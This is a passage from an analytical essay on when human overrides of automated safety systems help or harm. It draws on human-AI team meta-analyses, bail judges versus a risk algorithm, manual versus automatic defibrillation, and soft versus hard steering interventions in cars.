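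Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decide whenever the first person and the AI disagree. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's answer as advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. On the disputed cases, it was about as accurate as always accepting the AI's answer. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. The method could suit a hospital that wants a human decision on every diagnosis, but it would not work for a driver in an emergency, who has nobody else to ask.

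### When both make the same mistakes

The formulas for r and s assume that the user is as likely to be right when the machine is wrong as when it is right, which is doubtful in fog or darkness. Suppose the user who is right 80% of the time is right in only half of the cases the machine gets wrong and in 83% of the others. The user's overall accuracy and willingness to follow advice are unchanged, but r falls from 40% to 25%, and accuracy with the override drops from 90.4% to 89.5%, slightly worse than the machine alone.

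The second opinions collected by Berger and colleagues suggest that people tend to find the same cases difficult as the AI does. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person gave the correct answer 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% of the time if it was wrong. If the difficulty of a case for people were unrelated to its difficulty for the AI, the second person should have done worse when the AI was right, because the first person had got those cases wrong and the others right.

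Shared mistakes do further harm if the user counts the shared evidence twice, an error that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls correlation neglect. In one of its examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A single flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, two flags raise the chance to 83%. But if both rely on the same feature of the same X-ray, the second flag leaves the chance at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the flags as independent will be overconfident and treat many healthy people.

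In a car, the equivalent mistake is to take the machine's inaction as confirmation. A driver who sees nothing on a dark road may feel surer that it is clear because the car is not braking. If the camera needs light as much as the driver does, both could miss a pedestrian in dark clothes, so the lack of braking is weak evidence that the road is clear.

In the framework, this overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the person ignores the overlap when using the AI to estimate some quantity, even a weak AI improves the estimate when the overlap is below one half, because it adds more new information than old. Above one half, a weak AI makes the estimate worse, because double counting does more harm than the new information does good. A stronger AI makes up for this harm, until it is good enough to do better without the person.

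The range of AI precision in which the person and the AI do best together can be narrow. In one case from the framework, the person's own information is as precise as the background knowledge available to everyone. If the overlap is 45%, the pair does best until the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the person. At 67%, the pair does best only while the AI is between 0.68 and 1.10 times as precise, and at 85% there is no such range. Improving the AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap if it keeps using the same kind of evidence, but adding a new kind of sensor can. Radar helps a driver in fog partly because it does not depend on what the driver can see.

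These thresholds come from a model in which people understand everything except the overlap, so they are not predictions for real drivers or doctors. They do help explain some harmful overrides, because a user who knows exactly how reliable the machine and their own judgement are can still combine the two badly by misjudging the overlap.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper put the 370 results on a common scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

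People and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the last figure approximates the effect of allowing an override when the AI is better, which was usually to make the results worse.

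The human-AI combinations performed better than people working alone (g = 0.64). A company that compares its staff's performance before and after they receive an AI system will therefore often see an improvement, even if the AI alone would have performed better still.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks that other researchers had tested with the same design and participant pool and equally accurate AI systems.

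| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The meta-analysis suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The experiments it pooled do not test this hypothesis directly, but the results for the reviews and the birds offer some support. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Choosing perfectly between their answers would then have gained about 15 points over the AI alone on the reviews and about 14 points over people alone on the birds. Against those same baselines, the participants lost four points on the reviews and gained nine on the birds, so they seem to have been much better at choosing between the two answers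 on the birds.

Berger and colleagues, by contrast, compared people who worked on the same task. Those who did better alone also did better with advice, but they were not systematically better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The two results are compatible because a task such as recognising birds may give almost everyone useful clues to the AI's mistakes, while differences between people on a single task matter less. A more accurate user also gains from an override without any special skill at judging the AI, because r rises and s falls as p increases.

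The evidence that explanations help people recognise mistakes is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on performance from explaining the AI's output or from showing how confident it was, and Berger and colleagues found no consistent improvement in people's ability to spot wrong advice.

The experiments in the 2024 review are old by the standards of AI, and most involved conventional rather than generative systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that continues the review and updates itself, puts the average effect at −0.35 compared with the better of people and AI, and at +0.53 compared with people alone. This suggests that the losses have not disappeared, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include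 the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence on whether people help AI than on whether AI helps people.

In both reviews, results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular system. Researchers also choose tasks that suit an experiment, and many ask paid volunteers to classify texts or images with an AI that errs on at least a fifth of cases. By the break-even condition, overrides should do relatively well with such error-prone systems. They often did harm even there, which is a discouraging sign for overriding more reliable machines, although trained operators may recognise errors far better than volunteers do.

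The participants may also have lacked the feedback they needed to become good users. An ideal user has to know how often the machine is wrong, and people naturally learn this by seeing how decisions turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the experiments neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them the outcome. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better where participants received this feedback. The finding fits the theory, but it is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways. It may also offer less help for safety systems, whose users may wait years for a single example to learn from.

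### When people reject advice they could have used

An experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) suggests that people sometimes override automation for reasons that have little to do with their ability to recognise errors. Almog wanted to explain why professionals such as bail judges overrule algorithms that predict better than they do. He asked 220 Americans to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, participants saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. He told them truthfully that the AI was right 85% of the time, and paid a bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

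All participants had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won. Half of them knew in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had followed the AI and compare it with the average. The review did not affect their pay, but expecting it made them about 7 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. The other group switched 79% of the time. Final accuracy was 78.2% for those who expected a review and 80.9% for the others. Both groups would have done better to accept every suggestion.

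Almog estimates that in these additional rejections, people gave up advice that was right 85% of the time for their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. He gets this by dividing the loss of accuracy by the 4.5-point drop in AI use over all 50 rounds. This calculation gives only the gap between the two figures, about 60 points. The 85% is the AI's accuracy over all images, and it may have been less accurate on those where it disagreed with people. If so, their own answers were right less than 25% of the time. The loss of accuracy and the drop in AI use are both small and fairly uncertain, so the gap could be noticeably smaller or larger. The estimate also doesn't cover the rejections that would have happened without the review, some of which may have been justified.

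The two groups' first answers were equally accurate, and both groups had the same information about the AI. The group under review therefore seems to have had the same ability but used it less well. Its members were more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call, and fewer of them strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, so some apparently knew they were holding back. In signal detection terms, the prospect of a review lowered their threshold for rejecting advice. An employer who records how often staff defer to a safety system could unintentionally have the same effect, and teaching staff to recognise the system's errors would not remove the cause.

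## From one user to a whole population

A car manufacturer decides once whether the accelerator can cancel the automatic brakes, and that decision covers everyone who drives the model. The break-even condition still applies, but r and s must now describe all those drivers together.

### A mixture of skilled and unskilled users

Suppose a machine errs on 1% of demands and has two kinds of user. Skilled users correct 80% of its errors and spoil one in 500 of its correct actions. Unskilled users correct 30% and spoil one in 50.

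| Per 10,000 demands | Skilled users | Unskilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 80 | 30 |
| Correct actions spoiled | 19.8 | 198 |
| Net failures prevented | 60 | −168 |
| Break-even error rate | 0.25% | 6.25% |

Over the same number of demands, unskilled users add almost three times as many failures as skilled users prevent. Giving everyone an override therefore helps only if skilled users face more than about 74% of demands. If each group faces half, the override adds 54 failures per 10,000 demands to the 100 that the machine would produce alone.

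Most of the gap between the groups comes from s. Skilled users correct 50 more errors than unskilled users and spoil 178 fewer correct actions.

If the machine errs on only 0.2% of demands, skilled users correct 16 errors per 10,000 demands but spoil about 20 correct actions. Even skilled users then do slight net harm, so no mix of the two groups makes the override worthwhile, and the manufacturer can decide against it without knowing what share of its customers are skilled.

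### Which average counts

The break-even condition uses averages across all users, with r averaged over all the machine's errors and s over all its correct actions. These averages may not resemble a typical user's rates. If 60% of drivers are skilled and all drivers meet equally many demands, the override makes the typical driver, who is skilled, safer. Across all drivers, however, it adds 31 failures per 10,000 demands when the machine errs 1% of the time.

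Giving every user equal weight can also mislead when some meet more demands than others. A driver who follows too closely or looks at a phone will trigger emergency braking more often than a careful driver, and may well be worse at judging whether the braking is right. Suppose 80% of drivers are skilled, but each unskilled driver meets twice as many demands. If every driver counts equally, the override appears to prevent a net 15 failures per 10,000 demands. But skilled drivers face only two thirds of the demands, less than the 74% needed for the override to break even, so it actually causes a net 16 failures per 10,000 demands.

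Unskilled users may also override more often. In the mixture above, an unskilled user changes the outcome on 228 demands in 10,000 and a skilled user on about 100. Of these overrides, 13% are corrections for the unskilled user and 80% for the skilled one. If skilled users face 70% of demands, a survey that averaged these percentages over users would put the share of corrections at 60%. The true share is 47%, because so many of the overrides come from unskilled users. When the harms are equal, more than half of overrides must be corrections for overriding to reduce harm, so relying on the survey's figure would lead to approving an override that does net harm.

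The machine may also err more often for some users, such as those who drive mostly at night. Those users then face a larger share of its errors than of its correct actions, so they should get more weight in r than in s.

### Evidence from bail judges

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled report group averages, which cannot show how many individuals improve on the machine. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined this by comparing individual bail judges with the algorithm that advised them.

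The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic US city and decided whether people who had been arrested should wait for trial at home or in jail. The law required them to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or a new arrest. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommended detention for about the riskiest 16% of defendants. The judges also received a report with information the algorithm did not use, including a description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer. They usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

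The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

Comparing the judges would be unfair if some had easier cases. The court ran around the clock with judges on rotating shifts, so which judge a person got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Angelova and colleagues also checked that defendants' observable characteristics did not differ systematically between judges.

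Judges also differed in strictness. A judge who releases 70% of defendants can have less misconduct among those released than one who releases 95%, without being any better at recognising who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. On this comparison, a judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release does exactly as well as the algorithm.

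This comparison needs outcomes that nobody can observe, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and a person in jail cannot miss a court date. Random assignment offers a way around this. Among defendants with risk scores below a given level, some judges release nearly everyone and others noticeably fewer. Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' release rates for this group against the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free. They repeated this for a range of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate. Without the random assignment, they could say only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

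An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points, and the remaining 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%.

These figures come from the 2023 working paper. The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same 90% and 10%, and finds that most judges' overrides are no better than random.

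The 2.4 points is an average weighted by cases, which is equivalent to an average over demands, so it is the relevant figure for a court deciding whether to let all its judges override. It is also fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.5. The 69% is much less certain. Its standard error is 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The results also depend on how the researchers extended the lines, but the main one holds under a more cautious method, which extends them only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumes the best or worst about everyone else. By that method, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

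The less accurate judges' performance doesn't seem to be explained by different priorities, such as preventing violent crime rather than missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed each kind of misconduct separately and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. These judges also weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who did better than the algorithm on one tended to do better on the other.

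### What separates better judges from worse

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. A judge who was 80% likely to be worse than the algorithm would therefore still count as high-skill.

The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, but they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the warnings in the report. They also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the drop reaching about 12 percentage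 points two work periods later, while the high-skill judges hardly changed. The low-skill judges had in effect become readier to overrule a recommendation to release without learning anything new about the defendant.

In a survey, the low-skill judges also attached more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the high-skill judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. Teaching low-skill judges what high-skill judges look for might raise their skill, but the study did not test this.

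### How far a bail court resembles a safety device

The most relevant similarity between bail courts and cars is that many people of different skill can overrule the same system. Judges also have information that the algorithm lacks, just as a driver may see a police officer waving traffic through. The study shows that this extra information, which is the usual argument for an override, is not enough, because most of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm despite having it.

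The two cases also differ. The algorithm only recommends, and a judge has minutes to read a report, while a driver has seconds to react to a car that is already braking. Even among the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, about 14% would have missed court or been arrested again, so the judges had more room to improve on it than drivers have with a car that is usually right. But the judges' task may be hard for anyone, because no judge can know what a defendant will do months later, while a driver can often see whether the road is empty.

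The results also come from one city and one algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found mixed results from comparisons of people's predictions with those of algorithms. They also found limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to the share of drivers or nurses who should not override a machine. The wide variation among people doing the same job is more likely to hold elsewhere.

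### Giving the override to some users only

If some users make the system safer by overriding it and others make it less safe, a designer can try to give the override only to the first group. The table shows the result for the earlier mixture of users, when each group faces half of the demands and a test passes 90% of skilled users and 20% of unskilled ones.

| Net failures prevented per 10,000 demands | Machine errs 1% of the time | Machine errs 0.5% of the time | Machine errs 0.2% of the time |
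|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may override | −54 | −82 | −99 |
| Only those who pass may override | 10 | −9 | −21 |
| Only skilled users may override | 30 | 10 | −2 |

With the least reliable machine, the test turns a loss of 54 into a gain of 10, although it wrongly admits one in five unskilled users. To break even in this population, the test has to pass skilled users at about 2.8 times the rate of unskilled ones. For the machine that errs half as often, the ratio rises to about 9, which this test does not reach. A designer who improves the machine may therefore also need a stricter test, and no test is strict enough for the most reliable machine.

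A simple test might let the machine act correctly 100 times in a simulator and fail anyone who spoils even one of those actions. It would pass 82% of the skilled users and 13% of the unskilled ones, which is good enough for the machine that errs 1% of the time. But it would also pass anyone who did nothing, so the simulator would have to include some errors for the candidate to correct. Even then, someone who was cautious in the simulator might behave differently on the road. Airlines can test pilots in simulators repeatedly, but a car manufacturer is unlikely to be able to do this with its customers.

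Among the bail judges, Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between skill and years of experience, having a law degree or having been a prosecutor. The only characteristic that predicted skill was a background in law enforcement, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. A court that reserved the override for its most experienced judges, instead of testing for skill, would have had no reason to expect better decisions.

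A judge's own record was more informative. If a judge's cases from the first half of the study suggested a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's, the rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points worse. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who was better than the algorithm. A driver who meets one real demand every few years will never build up such a record.

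Holding people accountable for their decisions does not identify the skilled ones either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behaviour soon after the election. In Almog's experiment, people who expected a review followed the AI less. Outside pressure can evidently make people either more or less willing to override, but neither study suggests that it makes them better at recognising the machine's errors.

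### Why users cannot select themselves

A simpler option would be to ship the car with the override switched off and let drivers who trust their own judgement switch it on. This works only if the more confident drivers are also the more skilled. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)*, Nees (2019) surveyed American drivers online and found, as earlier studies had, that most consider themselves safer than the average driver.

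They could all be right, because if 80% of drivers are skilled and the rest are much worse, 80% are better than average. But if only half are skilled, you can't identify that half by a belief that most drivers hold. Suppose 80% of drivers switch the override on. Even if they include every skilled driver, they also include 60% of the unskilled ones, and with a machine that errs 1% of the time, the override causes a net 20 failures per 10,000 demands. Once more than about 68% of drivers switch it on, it does net harm however closely confidence matches skill.

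Nees also asked how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads. Most wanted it to be safer than they thought they were. Drivers who judge a machine by that standard will probably want an override even when the machine drives better than they do. The study did not measure how well anyone drove, so it cannot show whether the most confident drivers were more skilled than the rest. If they were, asking drivers would be better than giving everyone the override, but it could still be worse than giving it to nobody.

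### Defibrillators for laypeople and professionals

Emergency medicine already gives people different amounts of authority according to their training. A defibrillator shocks a heart in cardiac arrest. The shock can help if the heart is quivering (ventricular fibrillation) or beating too fast to pump blood (ventricular tachycardia), but not if it has no electrical activity (asystole) or has activity but produces no pulse (pulseless electrical activity).

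The automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in stations and offices analyse the heart rhythm and determine whether a shock is needed. With a semi-automatic model, the rescuer then presses a button. A bystander can fail to press it, but cannot deliver a shock that the device has not advised. According to *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005), there is evidence that AED use by laypeople improves survival. In manual mode, a professional reads the rhythm on a screen and decides alone. The European Resuscitation Council (2025) lists manual defibrillation among the advanced treatments that health care professionals can add to basic life support and AEDs. Some services have different rules for different professionals. In one service, described in *Quality of cardiopulmonary resuscitation in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, ambulance staff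 had to use the automatic mode, while physicians normally read the rhythm themselves.

Manual mode replaces the automation entirely, so studies of it compare a person with a machine and do not measure r and s. But they do show whether trained people can be trusted with a decision that the device does not let anyone else make.

AEDs make more mistakes than their reputation might suggest. In *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators* (2015), physicians reviewed 837 rhythm analyses from 135 patients treated by ambulance crews. The devices missed 23 of the 148 rhythms that called for a shock (16%) and advised a shock for 25 of the 689 that did not (4%). The reviewers considered six of the missed or delayed shocks clinically relevant. Patients received 15 needless shocks, which the reviewers assumed did no significant harm because the patients' rhythms did not get worse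 afterwards.

Professionals vary widely in how well they do the same task. In 2019, Derkenne, Jost and colleagues showed 60 real heart-rhythm recordings to 190 French emergency physicians for *Assessment of emergency physicians’ performance in identifying shockable rhythm*. The median physician chose to shock 91% of the rhythms that needed it and correctly withheld a shock for 91% of those that did not. A quarter of the physicians correctly withheld a shock for 80% or fewer of the rhythms that did not need one. Almost all of the physicians recognised ventricular tachycardia and coarse fibrillation, which have the best prognosis, but the median physician recognised only 60% of cases of fine fibrillation, in which the signal is faint.

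A physician with the median error rates would miss about 13 shocks and give about 62 needless ones on the 837 rhythms from the AED study, where the devices missed 23 and gave 25 needless ones. The physician would make more mistakes in total but do less harm if a missed shock is at least four times as bad as a needless one. A physician at the lower quartile on both measures would miss 28 shocks and give 138 needless ones, which is worse than the AEDs on both counts. These comparisons are rough because the physicians were looking at recordings on a website, while the AEDs were working on patients whom rescuers were moving and touching. Medians also describe a typical physician, but a health service needs the average over patients.

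Studies report different rates of needless shocks by trained crews using manual mode. In *Comparison of hands-off time during CPR with manual and semi-automatic defibrillation*, which tested paramedics on a manikin, 12% of shocks in manual mode were inappropriate, compared with none in automatic mode. *The association between manual mode defibrillation, pre-shock pause duration and appropriate shock* (2015) examined real cardiac arrests and found that only 1.0% of shocks by advanced paramedics were inappropriate, and 0.7% of those by basic paramedics trained to use manual mode. The 0.7% figure is encouraging for training, because basic paramedics would normally have used the automatic mode. But the low rates may reflect the choice of patients as much as the paramedics' skill, because the study included only patients whose first rhythm called for a shock, which left crews few chances to give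 a needless one.

An AED can also do harm even when its decision is right, because rescuers have to stop pressing on the chest while it analyses the rhythm. The break-even condition leaves out this harm. *Quality of basic life support* cites an estimate that survival falls by 14% for every five seconds added to the pause around the shock, and found that the length of this pause varied almost fourfold between AED models.

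*Beyond the pre-shock pause* (2013) followed 44 cardiac arrests in Wellington, New Zealand, in which paramedics gave 203 shocks. In the 30 seconds before a shock, the median interruption to chest compressions was 7 seconds in manual mode and 14 in automatic mode. The patient's circulation returned in 18.5% of cases with manual mode and 8.3% with automatic mode. The study was small, and the paramedics chose the mode themselves, so those surest of the rhythm may have preferred manual mode.

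*Manual Versus Semiautomatic Rhythm Analysis and Defibrillation for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Nehme, Andrew and colleagues, 2017) avoided that problem by studying a service that switched from manual to semi-automatic defibrillation in October 2012. It compared 10,224 cardiac arrests under the old protocol with 4,552 under the new one. After the change, crews gave more of the first shocks within two minutes of arriving, but the odds of surviving to leave hospital were 29% lower after adjustment for differences between patients and for trends over time. Another change around the same time could have contributed, but Nehme and colleagues had expected the semi-automatic mode to do better, so they are unlikely to have been biased toward this result. They recommend training advanced crews to use manual mode.

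*A comparison of biphasic manual and semi-automatic external defibrillation*, a systematic review, concludes the opposite, that modern semi-automatic devices are superior. Only two studies met its criteria, and one covers the same 14,776 cases as Nehme and colleagues. The review bases its verdict on faster first shocks and fewer inappropriate ones, although survival in those 14,776 cases got worse. It argues more convincingly that new devices, which can detect a shockable rhythm in three seconds, would remove much of the advantage of manual mode. Older hospital evidence is also mixed. ILCOR (2005), the international committee that reviews resuscitation research, found no randomised trials in hospitals but cited one study in which more patients survived when staff used an AED.

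For well-trained ambulance crews, the evidence on survival somewhat favors manual mode, mainly because of one large study. That evidence is no reason to offer manual mode to bystanders, who cannot read a heart rhythm.

One kind of defibrillator, worn by patients at high risk of cardiac arrest, detects dangerous rhythms by itself but lets the wearer stop an impending shock by pressing buttons. In *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk*, 26 of 6,043 patients received an inappropriate shock, and in 13 instances the device had misread the heart's signal and the patient had not pressed the buttons. Patients need no medical skill to use this override well. Someone in ventricular fibrillation loses consciousness within seconds, so a person awake enough to press the buttons probably does not need the shock. This inference is less reliable for ventricular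 tachycardia, which can leave a patient conscious for a while, and it would fail if a bystander pressed the buttons.

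## Warnings, soft limits and hard limits

A car manufacturer can rarely choose which drivers may override a safety system, but it can choose how much effort an override takes. Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning, a stiff steering wheel and a wheel that stops responding for a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, describe how this mistake can happen. A driver stuck behind a slow car watches a very fast car pass in the next lane, then starts to steer into that lane without noticing a second car behind the fast one.

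### The chance of preventing the accident

Two things have to go right before any of the three designs can help. The computer has to detect that the driver is changing lanes, which has probability P(“A”|A), and it has to recognise that the next lane is unsafe, which has probability P(“U”|U). The letters in quotation marks stand for what the computer concludes and the plain letters for what is true. With hard protection nothing more is needed. With the other two designs the driver also has to break off the manoeuvre (BO), so the chances of preventing an accident are:

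hard protection: P(“A”|A) × P(“U”|U)

soft protection: P(“A”|A) × P(“U”|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

warning: P(“A”|A) × P(“U”|U) × P(BO|warning)

Inagaki and Sheridan leave these probabilities as symbols. Suppose the computer detects 98% of lane changes and recognises 95% of dangers, and drivers abandon the lane change 80% of the time when the wheel stiffens and 60% of the time after a warning. Hard protection would then prevent about 93% of the accidents, soft protection 74% and a warning 56%.

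| Per 100 dangerous lane changes | Hard protection | Soft protection | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer does not detect the lane change | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Computer wrongly concludes that the lane is safe | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Driver carries on regardless | 0 | 18.6 | 37.2 |
| Accidents prevented | 93.1 | 74.5 | 55.9 |

Multiplying the first two probabilities assumes that the computer's two kinds of mistake are independent. The assumption hardly matters at these values, because the chance that both steps succeed is between 93% and 95% however the mistakes are related. Better sensors would not make the warning much more effective. Even with perfect sensors, it would prevent only 60% of the accidents, because it fails mostly when drivers carry on despite it.

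### The cost of blocking a safe lane change

The computer can also mistake a free lane for a dangerous one. Inagaki and Sheridan give the probability of this error, which is the same for all three designs, and compare its consequences in words. The calculation below extends their model by assigning numerical penalties to those consequences, again with invented figures.

Suppose 1% of attempted lane changes are dangerous, the computer wrongly classifies 2% of safe situations as dangerous, and 90% of drivers push through when the wheel stiffens in a safe situation. Out of 10,000 attempted lane changes, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe.

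| Per 10,000 attempted lane changes | Hard protection | Soft protection |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 6.9 | 25.5 |
| Safe lane changes prevented | 194 | 19.4 |

Hard protection avoids 18.6 more accidents but also blocks 174.6 more safe lane changes. It is therefore better only if an accident is more than about 9.4 times as bad as a blocked safe lane change.

Whether blocking lane changes is justified depends heavily on how rare dangerous ones are, even though a driver who has to wait behind a slow car loses only a few seconds. If one attempt in 1,000 is dangerous, an accident has to be about 95 times as bad as a blocked manoeuvre to justify blocking. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, it has to be about 9,500 times as bad, because there are fewer accidents to prevent but almost as many false blocks.

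In a third kind of mistake, the computer may wrongly conclude that a driver who intends to stay in lane is about to leave it. A warning then annoys the driver, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the driver may never notice a stiff or unresponsive wheel, because it resists only when someone steers against it. This advantage disappears if the car also sounds an alert.

### Where the driver's skill comes in

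Pushing through the stiff wheel is an override, so the earlier notation applies if r and s cover only the occasions when the wheel resists. The share of wrongly resisted drivers who push through is r, here 0.9, and the share of rightly resisted drivers who push through is s, here 0.2. If u is the share of attempts that are dangerous, hard protection is better when

cost of an accident / cost of a blocked safe manoeuvre > (r/s) × (1 − u)P(“U”|S) / (u P(“U”|U)),

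where P(“U”|S) is the 2% chance that the computer finds danger in a safe situation. The chance of detecting the lane change cancels out, because it affects good and bad interventions alike. A skilled driver yields when wrong and pushes through when right, which raises r/s and makes soft protection more attractive.

| | Pushes through when the lane is free (r) | Pushes through when it is not (s) | Hard protection is better if an accident costs more than |
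|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled driver | 95% | 5% | 40 blocked manoeuvres |
| Driver in the example | 90% | 20% | 9.4 blocked manoeuvres |
| Less skilled driver | 60% | 50% | 2.5 blocked manoeuvres |

The table probably understates the difference, because skilled drivers also start fewer dangerous lane changes. If only 0.1% of the more skilled driver's attempts are dangerous, the 40 becomes 400.

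Drivers can use this kind of skill only when they can see the hazard. *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Muslim and Itoh, describes a simulated car that took this into account. If the driver could see the other car through the window or in a mirror, the wheel stiffened. If the other car was in the blind spot, which drivers could not see in this simulator, the computer took over the steering. Forty drivers, ten per design, each faced four dangerous lane changes. There were 27 collisions without an aid, 10 with a wheel that only stiffened, 5 with the adaptive system and none with hard protection in every case.

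Soft protection thus removed 17 of the 27 collisions, or 63%, less than the 80% assumed above. With a break-off rate of 63%, the cost ratio at which hard protection becomes better falls from 9.4 to about 5. But the groups were small, and because the computer could detect every hazard in the test, the experiment measured only the benefits of hard protection, not its drawbacks.

Muslim and Itoh then had 42 other drivers use the adaptive system in weekly sessions. In 168 dangerous lane changes per session, they had 77 collisions without the system, 26 after reading its manual, 8 after further training and none after a final round. The drivers met the same kinds of hazard every week, so they would probably have improved somewhat with practice alone. The sessions also did not test whether drivers could override a false alarm. Every intervention was correct, so a driver who had learned always to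 give way to the system would have scored perfectly.

### When the block causes the crash

Blocking a lane change usually delays the driver by only a few seconds, but it could occasionally be fatal. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, an essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki (2018) imagines a petrol tanker braking suddenly just ahead of a car. It is too late to avoid a collision by braking, so the driver swerves without time to check the next lane. The computer has detected a car there and keeps the wheels straight. The surprised driver turns the steering wheel harder, and the car hits the tanker. With soft protection, the driver could have overridden the computer by steering harder, risking a less serious collision with the car in the next lane.

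Inagaki and Sheridan's model would count this as an accident prevented, because it includes only the traffic in the next lane. The calculation can be extended to include escapes into a lane that is actually free. Suppose that each blocked escape ends in a crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, and that other blocked lane changes do no harm. Hard protection then does more harm than soft protection if more than about 11% of the wrongly blocked manoeuvres are escapes. If only one attempted lane change in 100,000 is dangerous, one escape among 9,500 wrongly blocked manoeuvres is enough.

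A simulator experiment in Alzamili's *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (2020) resembled the tanker case. The system reacted when the driver turned the wheel about two degrees towards a nearby car. For 24 drivers, the wheel's resistance then rose from 1 to 9.6 newton metres, which they could overcome. For another 24, the computer kept the car in its lane however they turned the wheel. Each driver met two hazards that the system was designed to handle and two that it was not. In one of the hazards it was not designed for, the system correctly resisted a lane change because of a motorbike in the blind spot, but then the car in front stopped so suddenly that braking alone would almost certainly not have prevented a collision.

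| Collisions in 48 critical events | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards within the design: vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Hazards within the design: car ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Hazards outside the design: vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Hazards outside the design: car ahead | 9 | 20 |

Hard protection did better on the hazards it was designed for and worse on the others. At these rates, it would result in fewer collisions overall if it was designed for more than two thirds of critical events. The numbers are too small for that fraction to be reliable, and the only clear difference was in collisions with the car ahead during hazards that hard protection was not designed for. Drivers also braked sooner with the stiff wheel. Alzamili suggests that the automatic steering distracted drivers because the wheel's position no longer matched the car's direction.

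### Whether extra effort filters out bad overrides

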